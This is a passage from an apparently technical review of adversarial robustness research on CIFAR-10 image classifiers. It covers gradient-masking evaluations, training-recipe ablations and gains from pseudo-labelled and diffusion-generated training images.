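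Under AutoAttack, the additions seem to gain 1.0 to 4.7 points, but under stronger attacks all four modified networks score 0.4 to 2.4 points below the originals. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA. For the neural-ODE network, it was enough to add perturbations made on the original network of Rebuffi and colleagues, which also fooled the modified copy. Without that test, the neural-ODE network's 71.28% under AutoAttack would have ranked above every other CIFAR-10 entry until 2024.

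All these figures are upper bounds, so they don't prove that MeanSparse makes a network less robust, but no evidence remains that it helps. RobustBench automatically flags the neural-ODE entry as potentially unreliable, but not the MeanSparse entries. A network can therefore lead on the standard test because of masked gradients without being flagged by the test's built-in check.

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) proposes a defence with a similar thresholding step and reports the missing test. Replacing the step's gradient with that of the identity function left robustness about the same. The computed gradient also matched an estimate made by changing the inputs slightly and measuring the change in output. These checks make gradient masking less likely, but the defence's own developers ran them, and outsiders have more reason to look for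 an attack that works.

### Rivals to adversarial training

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported accuracy under attack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without any adversarial training, and about 78% and 51% with a little. Its network receives each image at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Several layers then make separate predictions, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car may not change the predictions of earlier layers.

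A procedure called CrossMax merges the layers' predictions. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores. In the released code, each class's final score is its third-highest across the layers, so no single overconfident layer can decide the outcome. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

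The claim had unusual support, because altering a picture to raise the score of a chosen class produced recognisable features of that class, as happens with many robust networks. This suggested that the gradients were meaningful, but Zhang and colleagues found that they were still a poor guide for an attacker with a small budget. Their plot of the loss around a picture was full of spikes. As a unit test, they also retrained the last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example within reach, and the original evaluation's attack found one only 60% of the time.

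They then built the attack in stages. The figures below are averages over ten runs on 100 test pictures.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + perturbations made on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over random runs (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

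The largest single drop on CIFAR-10, 21 points, came from making the perturbations on a copy of the network without CrossMax, which had masked weaknesses the network still had. Combining these results with a second attack, based on Auto-PGD, brought the final figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. Sampling error can't explain a drop of 50 points, even with a sample of only 100 pictures. The version with adversarial training, which was supposed to reach 78%, was not tested because its weights and training code were not public.

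An earlier version of this evaluation mistakenly used perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget, because each stage measured its changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. Fort found the error, and Zhang and colleagues now save the final images and check them with a separate program.

Purification instead cleans the picture before passing it to an ordinary classifier. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) describes the best-known version, DiffPure, which adds a little noise to the picture, enough to swamp the attacker's perturbation, and then uses a diffusion model (a generative model that makes pictures by removing noise in small steps) to recover a clean one. Its makers reported 70.64% on CIFAR-10 in 2022, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), when the adversarial-training record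 was 66.56%.

DiffPure is hard to test properly because an exact gradient has to work backwards through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and each run draws new noise. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned the usual tests because the attacks were often tailored to adversarially trained networks. *ADBM* (2024) reduced the memory needed by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, and averaged gradients over many runs. Under that attack DiffPure kept 45.83% accuracy, about the same as the adversarially trained network of 2017. Both papers also propose their own purification methods, which look better if DiffPure scores low. But that incentive is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* also accepts that the early results were overestimates.

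### Automating the attacker

Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy broke all thirteen defences they tested. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates part of this work. Its program builds an ensemble from the attacks in AutoAttack, whereas Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's own ensemble by hand. The program still selects from known attacks, and would not by itself detect that CrossMax should be removed.

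Large language models might be able to automate attacks on defences, because they can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure this. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real defences but only 54% of the exercises, so success on exercises is a poor guide to success on research code. Coding agents have improved greatly since these results came out in March 2025, so a current model would probably break well over 21% of the real defences.

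### How far adversarially trained networks move

AutoAttack lowered the scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks in 2020, typically by two to six points, because earlier papers had used weaker attacks. The scores have hardly changed since then. Gowal, Rebuffi and their colleagues added an attack that targets each wrong class in turn when testing eleven of their CIFAR-10 networks, and robust accuracy fell by between 0.01 and 0.13 points. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues still has its 2020 AutoAttack score.

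*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested a possible weak point in AutoAttack, which targets only the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-100 has 99. MALT picks more promising targets by treating the network as roughly linear near the image. It beats AutoAttack on several robust networks and runs more than five times faster. On the leading CIFAR-100 network, however, it lowered robust accuracy only from 42.67% to 42.66%, or by one image in 10,000, according to RobustBench. On a smaller network from the same team, it lowered robust accuracy by six images.

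New attacks can look stronger than they are. Cina, Rony and colleagues, who built AttackBench to compare attacks, point out that each new one outperforms its predecessors under different settings and computing budgets. Most of these attacks also rely on gradients, so they could all miss the same weaknesses. But gradient-based attacks, with a few adjustments, lowered the measured robustness of *Ensemble everything everywhere* by 50 points and DiffPure by 25. Finding a weakness of a point or two in the newest adversarially trained networks could still reorder the top of the leaderboard, but nearly all of the thirty-point rise since 2017 would remain.

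## Experiments on the training recipe and model size

Several teams have trained series of CIFAR-10 networks, changing one setting at a time, to find out what produced the gains that survive stronger attacks. They found that some of the gains credited to new training losses came from ordinary settings that most papers barely discussed, such as when training stops.

### Early stopping

Training usually runs for a fixed number of epochs, and the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) drops tenfold once or twice. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that adversarially trained classifiers get worse when trained too long, which rarely happens to ordinary ones. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy on test pictures under a ten-step PGD attack. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after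 the first learning-rate drop at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though accuracy on attacked training pictures kept rising. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

Early stopping, which means using the network saved near its peak performance, gains 8.2 points here. Choosing that peak by test score would be mild cheating, so Rice and colleagues also held back 1,000 training images and used those to choose it. On the small PreActResNet-18 network, the version chosen this way had a test score of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the version with the best test score.

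Early stopping also accounts for much of the lead Zhang and colleagues reported for TRADES. Their code stops training one epoch after the learning rate drops, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained to the end. When Rice and colleagues kept training TRADES, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. When they stopped Mądry and colleagues' 2017 method early, it reached 57.7% under the kind of attack Zhang and colleagues had used, slightly above the 56.6% published for TRADES.

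Rice and colleagues also tried other remedies for overfitting on the PreActResNet-18, including penalties on large weights, blanking out a patch of each picture (Cutout) and blending pairs of pictures (MixUp). At the end of training, these networks scored between 44.8% and 51.2%. Their best snapshots beat plain early stopping by at most 0.4 points. Only extra training pictures made a clear difference, raising the best snapshot to 59.8%. Wider networks also overfitted, but they were more robust than narrow ones both at their peak and at the end of training.

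All these figures come from PGD attacks, and AutoAttack would lower them by a few points. Under AutoAttack, a WRN-34-20 that Rice and colleagues trained with early stopping scores 53.42%, and a smaller WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES scores 53.08%. The scores are nearly equal, but the difference in network size favors the older loss, which Rice and colleagues used.

### Weight decay and other unreported settings

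*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tabulated the settings of 21 adversarial-training methods and found little agreement. Training ran for between 30 and 300 epochs, and the methods used three strengths of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to discourage overfitting. Pang and colleagues then trained a WRN-34-10 with the 2017 loss and early stopping, changing only the weight decay.

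| Weight decay | Methods using it | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4 | 85.87% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 9 | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 8 | 86.07% | 52.19% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes, so testing only on unaltered images would not reveal the problem. With less weight decay, the network learns faster at first but overfits sooner. Pang and colleagues tested whether the timing of overfitting alone explained the problem by lowering the learning rate earlier, before the networks overfitted. The strongest weight decay still gave the best results.

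The 52.19% result uses the same loss and architecture as the 2017 network, which scores 44.04%, and is only 0.89 points below TRADES. So about eight of the nine points between the first two records in the CIFAR-10 table could be gained without a new loss.

Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 also improved TRADES, by 2.0 to 3.8 points depending on the network and other settings (the paper's text says about 4). At the higher weight decay, a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES scored 53.83%, 1.64 points more than with the 2017 loss. This is a much smaller advantage than the original comparison suggested.

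Most of the other settings mattered less. On a ResNet-18, gradually raising the learning rate or the perturbation budget at the start of training made almost no difference. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, was an exception. Switching from the usual one to Adam, a popular alternative, lowered the score by 4.5 points.

Some methods end the training attack soon after it first succeeds. This shortcut raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by three to four points but lowered its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to between 45.96% and 46.60%. Under ten-step PGD, a weaker test, accuracy fell by less than one point, so a team relying on PGD would have mistaken the shortcut for an improvement.

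### Loss, averaging, activation and shape

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 networks, most of them variations on a WRN-28-10. They ran their starting recipe, the 2017 loss with early stopping, ten times and got 50.80% with a spread of 0.23 points, so a gain of one point on this network is unlikely to be luck. For each other setting, they trained two networks and kept the one that did better on held-back images. Their attack combines parts of AutoAttack with an attack that targets each wrong class in turn. Its scores are within a few hundredths of a point of AutoAttack's on two networks where both are known.

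TRADES gained about a point, in line with the results of Pang and colleagues. Another loss, MART, which puts more weight on images the network gets wrong, gained as much when training used CIFAR-10 alone but nothing when it used extra images. A large network trained with MART scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD and 60.63% under the stronger attack, so part of its apparent robustness was gradient masking.

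Weight averaging gained slightly more than TRADES. The trainer keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and after every step nudges it towards the current weights θ:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = 0.999, the copy is roughly an average over the last thousand steps. The trainer tests the copy and leaves the training unchanged. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, the averaged network reached a higher peak than the ordinary one and stayed near that peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point matters less.

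They also replaced the activation function, which transforms each value between layers. The usual one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner at zero. Switching to Swish, which is smooth, gained about a point. Other smooth functions didn't reliably help, so smoothness alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

A WRN-46-15 is deeper and narrower than a WRN-28-20 and takes about as long to train, but it was 0.96 points more robust (0.66 points with extra training images).

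*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) works on the weights in a different way. Ordinary adversarial training attacks only the pictures, but this method also attacks the weights. At each step it finds the small change to the weights that raises the loss most, then trains the network to do well despite that change. The change to each layer is limited in proportion to the size of that layer's weights. The method aims for a solution where small changes to the weights do little harm, on the theory that such solutions carry over better from training pictures to new ones. It briefly held the CIFAR-10 record, but this is weaker evidence for the method than a controlled comparison would be.

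### Why CutMix needs weight averaging

Augmentation alters the training pictures so that the network rarely sees the same one twice. The standard form on CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border and then crops a random 32 × 32 square. Richer forms help ordinary classifiers a great deal, but they had not helped adversarial training in experiments by Rice and colleagues, in those by Gowal and colleagues, or in the weight-perturbation paper. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) found that they do help when combined with weight averaging. (A version of the result had appeared that March in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*.) The most effective augmentation was CutMix, which replaces a patch of one picture with a patch of another. The scores below are for a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES.

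| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 42.27% | 49.74% | 7.47 |
| cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.78 |
| cropping replaced by CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% | about 5.0 |

The 52.5% figure is inferred from another comparison in the paper, which doesn't report it directly. Based on that figure, CutMix does about a point worse than cropping when averaging is off and three points better when it is on, so anyone who tested CutMix without averaging would have dropped it.

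Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by how robust accuracy changes late in training. With cropping, it starts falling soon after the learning rate drops, so a long average mixes good weights with worse ones. With CutMix, it stays level. Three snapshots from one CutMix run had nearly the same total score, but on 10,000 test pictures each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. Averaging the predictions of equally good networks that fail on different pictures cancels some of the errors. Averaging their weights has a similar effect, provided the network behaves almost linearly over the range of weights involved.

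Two further experiments support the explanation. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks gained 3.82 points over using one of them, so combining networks helps. When Rebuffi and colleagues varied τ, the cropping network did best at τ = 0.9925, which averages over roughly the last 130 steps. The CutMix network kept improving as the average grew longer.

MixUp, which blends two whole images, gained only 0.91 points over cropping and worked best when the blend stayed close to one of the originals. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending destroys fine detail needed for robustness, while CutMix preserves that detail within each patch.

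The largest network, a WRN-70-16, reached 60.07% robust accuracy with CutMix and 57.17% with cropping, both without external data. CutMix helped all four sizes of WideResNet by about the same amount, but it added only 1.76 points on the smaller ResNet-18.

Without extra images, moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 in these runs gained 2.73 points with cropping and 2.57 with CutMix. On the leaderboard, the same move gained 2.72 points among networks trained on 100 million synthetic images. With a well-tuned recipe, size therefore seems to help about as much without extra images as with them. The smaller gains in *LAS-AT* and in Gowal and colleagues' own runs, mentioned earlier, had suggested that size helps little when data are scarce.

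### Why the gains do not add up

The table lists gains measured on CIFAR-10's own images. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class a probability somewhat below 1. Softplus is another smooth activation function.

| Change | Study | Network | Score before | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Rice and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 48.6% (PGD) | 8.2 |
| Weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 | Pang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 48.72% | 3.47 |
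| Label smoothing | Pang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 52.19% | 0.81 |
| Softplus in place of ReLU | Pang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 52.19% | 0.51 |
| TRADES in place of the 2017 loss | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 50.80% | 1.11 |
| Weight averaging | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 50.80% | 1.41 |
| Swish in place of ReLU | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 50.80% | 0.8 |
| CutMix in place of cropping, with averaging | Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 3.06 |
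| WRN-70-16 in place of WRN-28-10, with CutMix | Rebuffi and colleagues | both | 57.50% | 2.57 |

The gains in the last column sum to about 22 points, which would raise the 2017 network from 44% to 66%, but the best result without extra images is 60.07%.

Part of the discrepancy arises because the early-stopping figure comes from a weaker attack and because a network can use Swish or Softplus but not both. The gains also overlap. Early stopping, weight decay and weight averaging all limit the damage from robust overfitting, so each helps less when another is already in use. In the augmentation experiment, weight averaging added 7.47 points without augmentation but only 0.78 with cropping. Pang and colleagues saw the same effect on a small scale. Label smoothing raised their WRN-34-10 to 53.00% and Softplus raised it to 52.70%, but using both gave only 52.91%.

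Techniques can also gain more together than the sum of their separate gains. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, the separate gains from TRADES, averaging and Swish add up to 3.3 points on a WRN-28-10. The three together gained 3.9 points on a WRN-34-20, though the larger batches in that run may have contributed. CutMix is the extreme case, since it helps a lot when combined with averaging but does slight harm otherwise.

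A setting that hurts one network can even help another. Gowal and colleagues tried lowering the learning rate along a smooth curve instead of in sudden drops. This lowered their WRN-28-10's score by 3.31 points when it trained on CIFAR-10 alone and by 0.54 with extra images. For larger networks with extra images, the smooth curve was better, and they used it for their best result. Separately measured gains are therefore not enough to predict how a whole recipe will score.

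### Varying six settings together

Interactions like these are visible only when several settings vary at once. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks to cover every combination of six settings: WideResNet size (four options), loss (the 2017 one or TRADES), activation function (two options), number of attack steps (five values from 1 to 10), synthetic images (with or without), and weight averaging (with or without). Training took more than ten thousand GPU hours.

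Debenedetti and colleagues predicted AutoAttack accuracy from the six settings using a gradient-boosting model, which here adds up 50 small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They fitted it to 70% of the networks, and it closely predicted the scores of the other 30%. This test is easier than it sounds, because each of those networks has near neighbours in the grid that differ in only one setting. It also gives little evidence of how well the model would predict the scores of networks larger than any they trained.

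The ranking that put synthetic data, the loss and the number of weights on top is based on importance scores, which measure how much a setting helps the prediction, not how many points it adds. The scores also depend on what the grid contains. Weight decay is missing from the ranking because it was not among the six settings, although Pang and colleagues found that it can matter more than the loss.

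The score for averaging also reflects training length, since the networks with averaging trained for 400 epochs and the others for 100. Training length alone can have a large effect. In Gowal and colleagues' runs with extra real images, training for 400 epochs instead of 100 added 5.2 points.

Robust overfitting plausibly explains why the loss and averaging mattered most without synthetic images, and why model size mattered more with them. With only 50,000 images, a network's main problem is memorising them, which a better loss or averaging reduces. Rebuffi and colleagues found that robust overfitting disappeared when they added 500,000 images, so the network's capacity then limits robustness more.

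The controlled comparisons support this only in part. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, extra images roughly halved the gain from averaging, from 1.41 to 0.73 points, as the explanation predicts, but barely changed the gain from TRADES, which went from 1.11 to 1.04. Larger models helped about as much without extra images in Rebuffi and colleagues' runs as they did with them on the leaderboard. The grid includes many weak recipes, such as training with one attack step, and size may help less when the rest of the recipe is poor.

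The grid also included a published recipe that trains a WRN-70-16 with TRADES, ten attack steps, averaging and 1 million synthetic images. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues reported 63.58% for it in 2021. Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92%, and the best of all their 320 networks reached only 60.14%. They had written their own training code, but they consulted the released code and checked the settings repeatedly. They suspect that the recipe depends on details too small for anyone to write down. They trained each combination only once, so luck may explain a little of the shortfall. At 3.66 points, the shortfall is larger than most of the gains in the table above, so a new method can look better than an old one because its developers reproduced the old one badly.

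### Recent methods on small networks

Much of the recent work on new methods uses networks far smaller than the record holders. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a module called A3 and tests it on a ResNet-18 and a WRN-34-10, using the same settings as several earlier papers. A3 sits near the end of the network and weakens each channel, or group of related features, by a factor it computes from the image. During training it also produces a version with the channels strengthened, and extra loss terms push the network to perform better with the weakened channels than with the strengthened ones.

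On CIFAR-10, A3 raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 47.28%. In the same comparison, a 2025 module called EMFF reached 45.84% and a 2026 one called FTA2C reached 45.42%. All three score below the 48.51% that Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached in 2020 without an added module. Its clean accuracy was 82.52%, compared with 84.37% for A3, so part of the difference may come from trading clean accuracy for robustness, but A3's weak 44.28% baseline more likely explains most of it. With TRADES, averaging, Swish and CutMix, Rebuffi and colleagues' ResNet-18 scored 52.28%.

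The gain from A3 also depends on the attack, at 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. This widened the gap between the two scores from 4.8 to 11.4 points. Gonçalves and colleagues designed the module to keep its gradients usable, but a gap that wide is a common sign of gradient masking, and an attack built for A3 might remove more of the gain.

Experiments of this size are still useful because they take little enough compute to repeat and can show that a change helps when everything else stays fixed. By comparison, Debenedetti and colleagues needed more than 16 days on four GPUs for one of their largest runs. But a gain on a small network may shrink or grow on a large one. Pang and colleagues found that smooth activation functions helped the ResNet-18 more than the WideResNets, while CutMix helped the WideResNets more. An improvement over a weak recipe may also duplicate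 a benefit that a better recipe already provides. To show that A3 could raise the record, someone would have to add it to a large network that already uses averaging, strong weight decay and synthetic images, and then attack the resulting model with a method designed for it.

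## Experiments on extra and generated training data

Rice, Wong and Kolter tried several remedies for robust overfitting, and only extra training images made a clear difference. CIFAR-10 has no spare labelled images, and paying people to label hundreds of thousands of new ones is expensive. In May 2019, two teams independently used a classifier to label new images instead.

### Pseudo-labels for new photographs

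The method, called pseudo-labelling, works because an ordinary classifier can be accurate without being robust. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 in the ordinary way on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, then used it to label 500,000 new pictures. This network had no defence against attack, but it labelled 96.0% of unaltered test pictures correctly, so its labels for the new pictures were mostly right. They then trained another WRN-28-10 with TRADES on the old and new pictures together, treating those labels as true. Half of every batch came from CIFAR-10, so each original picture appeared ten times as often as each new one.

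The new pictures came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection whose makers entered keywords into image search engines and shrank the results to 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of the same collection, so the pictures look alike, but most of the collection shows things outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues trained a selection network to sort pictures into the ten classes or "none of these". They then removed near-copies of CIFAR-10 test pictures from the collection and kept the 50,000 pictures per class that the network classified with the highest confidence. The selected set still contained many labelling errors, and many pictures labelled "frog" or "deer" showed neither animal.

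The new network classified 62.5% of pictures correctly under a PGD attack tuned against it, compared with 55.4% for the TRADES network (the lead is slightly smaller under AutoAttack). A WRN-28-10 that the team trained with the TRADES settings and early stopping, but without the new pictures, reached 54.1%, so the new pictures added about eight points on that architecture. Certified accuracy also rose, from 58.6% to 63.8% at a budget of 2/255 with a training method that allows proofs, so better resistance to this particular attack can't be the whole explanation.

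Adding the same 500,000 images to an ordinary classifier's training data raised its clean accuracy only from 96.0% to 96.4%, and it still misclassified every attacked image.

### Inputs matter more than labels

Carmon and colleagues used SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with 531,000 extra labelled pictures, to measure the harm done by imperfect labels. Training on the 73,000 core pictures alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. Adding the extra pictures with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%. Adding them with their true labels raised it to 86.4%, so nearly all of the gain was possible without the true labels.

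Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, found much the same on CIFAR-10. With 4,000 labelled images, they reached 32.5% robust accuracy under a fairly weak 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised this to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when the same images were labelled. When they deliberately corrupted the labels, robust accuracy hardly changed until about a fifth were wrong, and it fell by less than ten points when half were wrong.

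Their explanation splits robust error as TRADES does, into errors on natural images and errors that appear only under attack. Most failures under attack are of the second kind, so the network mainly has to learn to keep its prediction stable around natural images. Training on a mislabelled image teaches the network the wrong class, but it still teaches this stability.

The choice of added pictures matters much more. Uesato and colleagues also drew on Tiny Images, and tested with a strong attack that targets each wrong class in turn. With a network as deep as the TRADES one, adding 200,000 pictures raised robust accuracy from 52.58% to 53.35%, but adding 500,000 lowered it to 48.99%. They attribute the drop to pictures that show none of the ten classes. Their filter ranked pictures by the confidence of a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, which had no option to reject such pictures. That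 may be why adding 500,000 pictures lowered their accuracy when the same number from the same source had helped the other team. Their best result, 56.30%, also required a network three times as deep, so only part of it is due to the data.

Carmon and colleagues tested whether the relevance of the extra images matters by replacing some or all of their selected images with random ones from Tiny Images. On a small network, random images alone gave a negligible gain, an even mix gave a noticeable one, and a set with 80% relevant images did about as well as the full selection. They found that 100,000 selected images gave about half the gain of 500,000, but they did not retune training for each amount.

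Researchers could not get much more training data from Tiny Images. The collection held few additional relevant pictures, and its creators later withdrew it because some images were offensive.

### How can a generator help?

A generative model can produce unlimited images, but one trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set uses no data that the classifier couldn't learn from directly. It is therefore surprising that its images help adversarial training at all, and the common view was that they don't help ordinary classifiers.

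*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), by Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, reported gains from generated images on five datasets. Images from diffusion models helped more than those from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator. To find out why, Sehwag's team trained a second network to tell generated images from real ones, then allowed increasingly large changes to the images. The faster this network's accuracy fell, the closer the generated images were to real ones, and this measure correctly predicted which generators would help most.

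Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, proposed that useful extra images must be varied and complement the training set. Crops and similar alterations stay close to the original image, so they fill in little of the space between images. To test this with a deliberately crude generator, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the 5,000 training images of each class and drew 100,000 random samples per class. The samples are coloured blurs, but when they made up a fifth of each batch, a WRN-28-10 gained 0.93 points of robust accuracy, about as much as it gains from TRADES or weight averaging. When they made up more than half, robust accuracy dropped.

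The full method minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big(\max_{\delta\in S}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat D}\Big(\max_{\delta\in S}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),g(x))\Big)$$

The first term is the 2017 loss on real images. The second term uses images drawn from the generator's distribution D̂ and labeled by an ordinary classifier g. The weight α is the share of real images in the mix.

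Gowal and colleagues then worked out when training on D̂ would be as good as training on the real distribution. The labelling classifier must be right about every realistic picture. If the robust network has limited capacity, the generator must also match the real distribution, because fitting pictures that never occur would use up some of that capacity. If capacity is unlimited, the generator only needs to have some chance of producing any realistic picture and never produce a picture that the labelling classifier gets wrong. Blurry samples from a Gaussian can help because a Gaussian gives some probability to every possible picture.

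An ordinary classifier can learn enough from the 50,000 training images to reach 96% clean accuracy, but a robust network trained on them memorises them instead. With generated images, the ordinary classifier can label many new examples, and the robust network must match those labels and keep its predictions stable when the images are perturbed. This largely explains why generated images help. The generator's design may also help, since it builds in assumptions about what images are like.

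However, the conditions are idealised, and no real labelling classifier meets the accuracy condition. The blurs also account for only a small part of the effect. Gowal and colleagues compared four generators and chose DDPM, an early diffusion model, because its samples covered the real distribution best. With 100 million of those samples, a WRN-70-16 reached 66.10% robust accuracy, 8.96 points above the same team's 2020 network trained without added images. Most of that gain must depend on the images being recognisable.

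### Better pictures

If realism matters, training on images from a better generator should make a classifier more robust. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, tested this by replacing DDPM with EDM, a diffusion model from 2022, and keeping the rest of an existing training recipe almost unchanged. Generators are usually judged by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, with lower scores being better. Without class labels, EDM has an FID of 1.97 and DDPM 3.17, though people can't see the difference.

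EDM can generate images of a requested class, so its images come with labels. To build a set of 1 million images, Wang and colleagues generated 5 million and kept the 20% of each class that an ordinary classifier was most confident about. For larger sets, they kept every generated image.

A WRN-28-10 trained on 1 million of these images for 400 epochs reached 63.35%. Two years earlier, it took 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs to reach 63.38% with the same architecture.

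They also varied the quality of the generated images by changing the number of denoising steps, since a diffusion model makes bad images with too few. The generator, the number of images and the training stayed fixed. The table shows some of their results for a WRN-28-10 with 1 million generated images. They either gave the generator a class to draw or used an ordinary classifier to label the images afterwards.

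| Class requested | Steps | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 5 | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
| yes | 10 | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| yes | 20 | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| yes | 40 | 1.88 | 91.03% | 63.03% |
| no | 5 | 37.78 | 88.00% | 57.19% |
| no | 10 | 2.64 | 89.40% | 61.92% |
| no | 20 | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |

Large differences in FID clearly matter, since lowering it from 35.54 to 2.48 raised the score by five points. The effect of small differences is less clear. Five repeats of the 20-step run varied by about 0.12 points, so its 0.32-point lead over the 40-step run could be partly luck. Even the poor five-step pictures gave a score more than three points above the 54.37% the network reached without generated pictures.

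FID does not fully predict how much generated images improve robustness. Class-conditional images generated in 10 steps have a worse FID than unconditional images generated in 20 steps (2.48 against 1.96), but the classifier trained on them is slightly more robust. At 20 steps, class conditioning added 1.36 points of clean accuracy and 0.90 points of robust accuracy. Some of the improvement over the DDPM networks, which relied on pseudo-labels, therefore probably comes from better labels or better-separated classes rather than more realistic images.

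### More pictures or longer training

Wang and colleagues define an epoch as 50,000 images regardless of how many were generated, so for the same number of epochs, a run with 50 million images takes no more computation than one with 1 million. This lets them vary the number of images without changing the length of training. The scores below are robust accuracies under AutoAttack for a WRN-28-10.

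| Generated pictures | 400 epochs | 800 epochs | 1,600 epochs | 2,400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | 53.13% | no figure | no figure |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.96% | no figure | no figure |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 65.53% | 66.34% | no figure |
| 20 million | 64.27% | 65.66% | 67.14% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | no figure | 67.17% | no figure |

(Longer runs generally used larger batches, and the share of real pictures varied between 20% and 30%. Both had small effects in separate tests.)

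At 400 epochs, the first million generated pictures added nine points, and the next 49 million added 1.2. Part of this flattening comes from the experiment's design. A 400-epoch run uses 35,000 generated pictures per epoch, or 14 million in total, so it can't get through a set of 20 million even once. The 1,600-epoch runs are a fairer test because they draw generated pictures 64 million times. In those runs, going from 5 to 20 million pictures added 0.8 points, but going from 20 to 50 million added almost nothing. For a network of this size, training on 20 million pictures about three times each worked as well as training on 50 million roughly once.

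With 20 million generated images and a fixed batch size, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%, while clean accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. Without generated images, doubling the training length lowered robust accuracy even at the best checkpoint.

Generated images reduced memorisation, as the gap between training and test accuracy shows. By the end of training, the network trained without them classified nearly all attacked training images correctly but only about 46% of attacked test images. The paper puts this gap at nearly 60 points, but a test accuracy of 46% allows a gap of at most 54. As the number of generated images grew, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose. AutoAttack accuracy dropped by 9.1 points between the best and last epochs with no generated images, by 5.4 with 100,000 and by 0.8 with 200,000. The drop was negligible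 from 500,000 on. Beyond that point, memorisation is no longer the problem, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the network is too small to use the remaining images.

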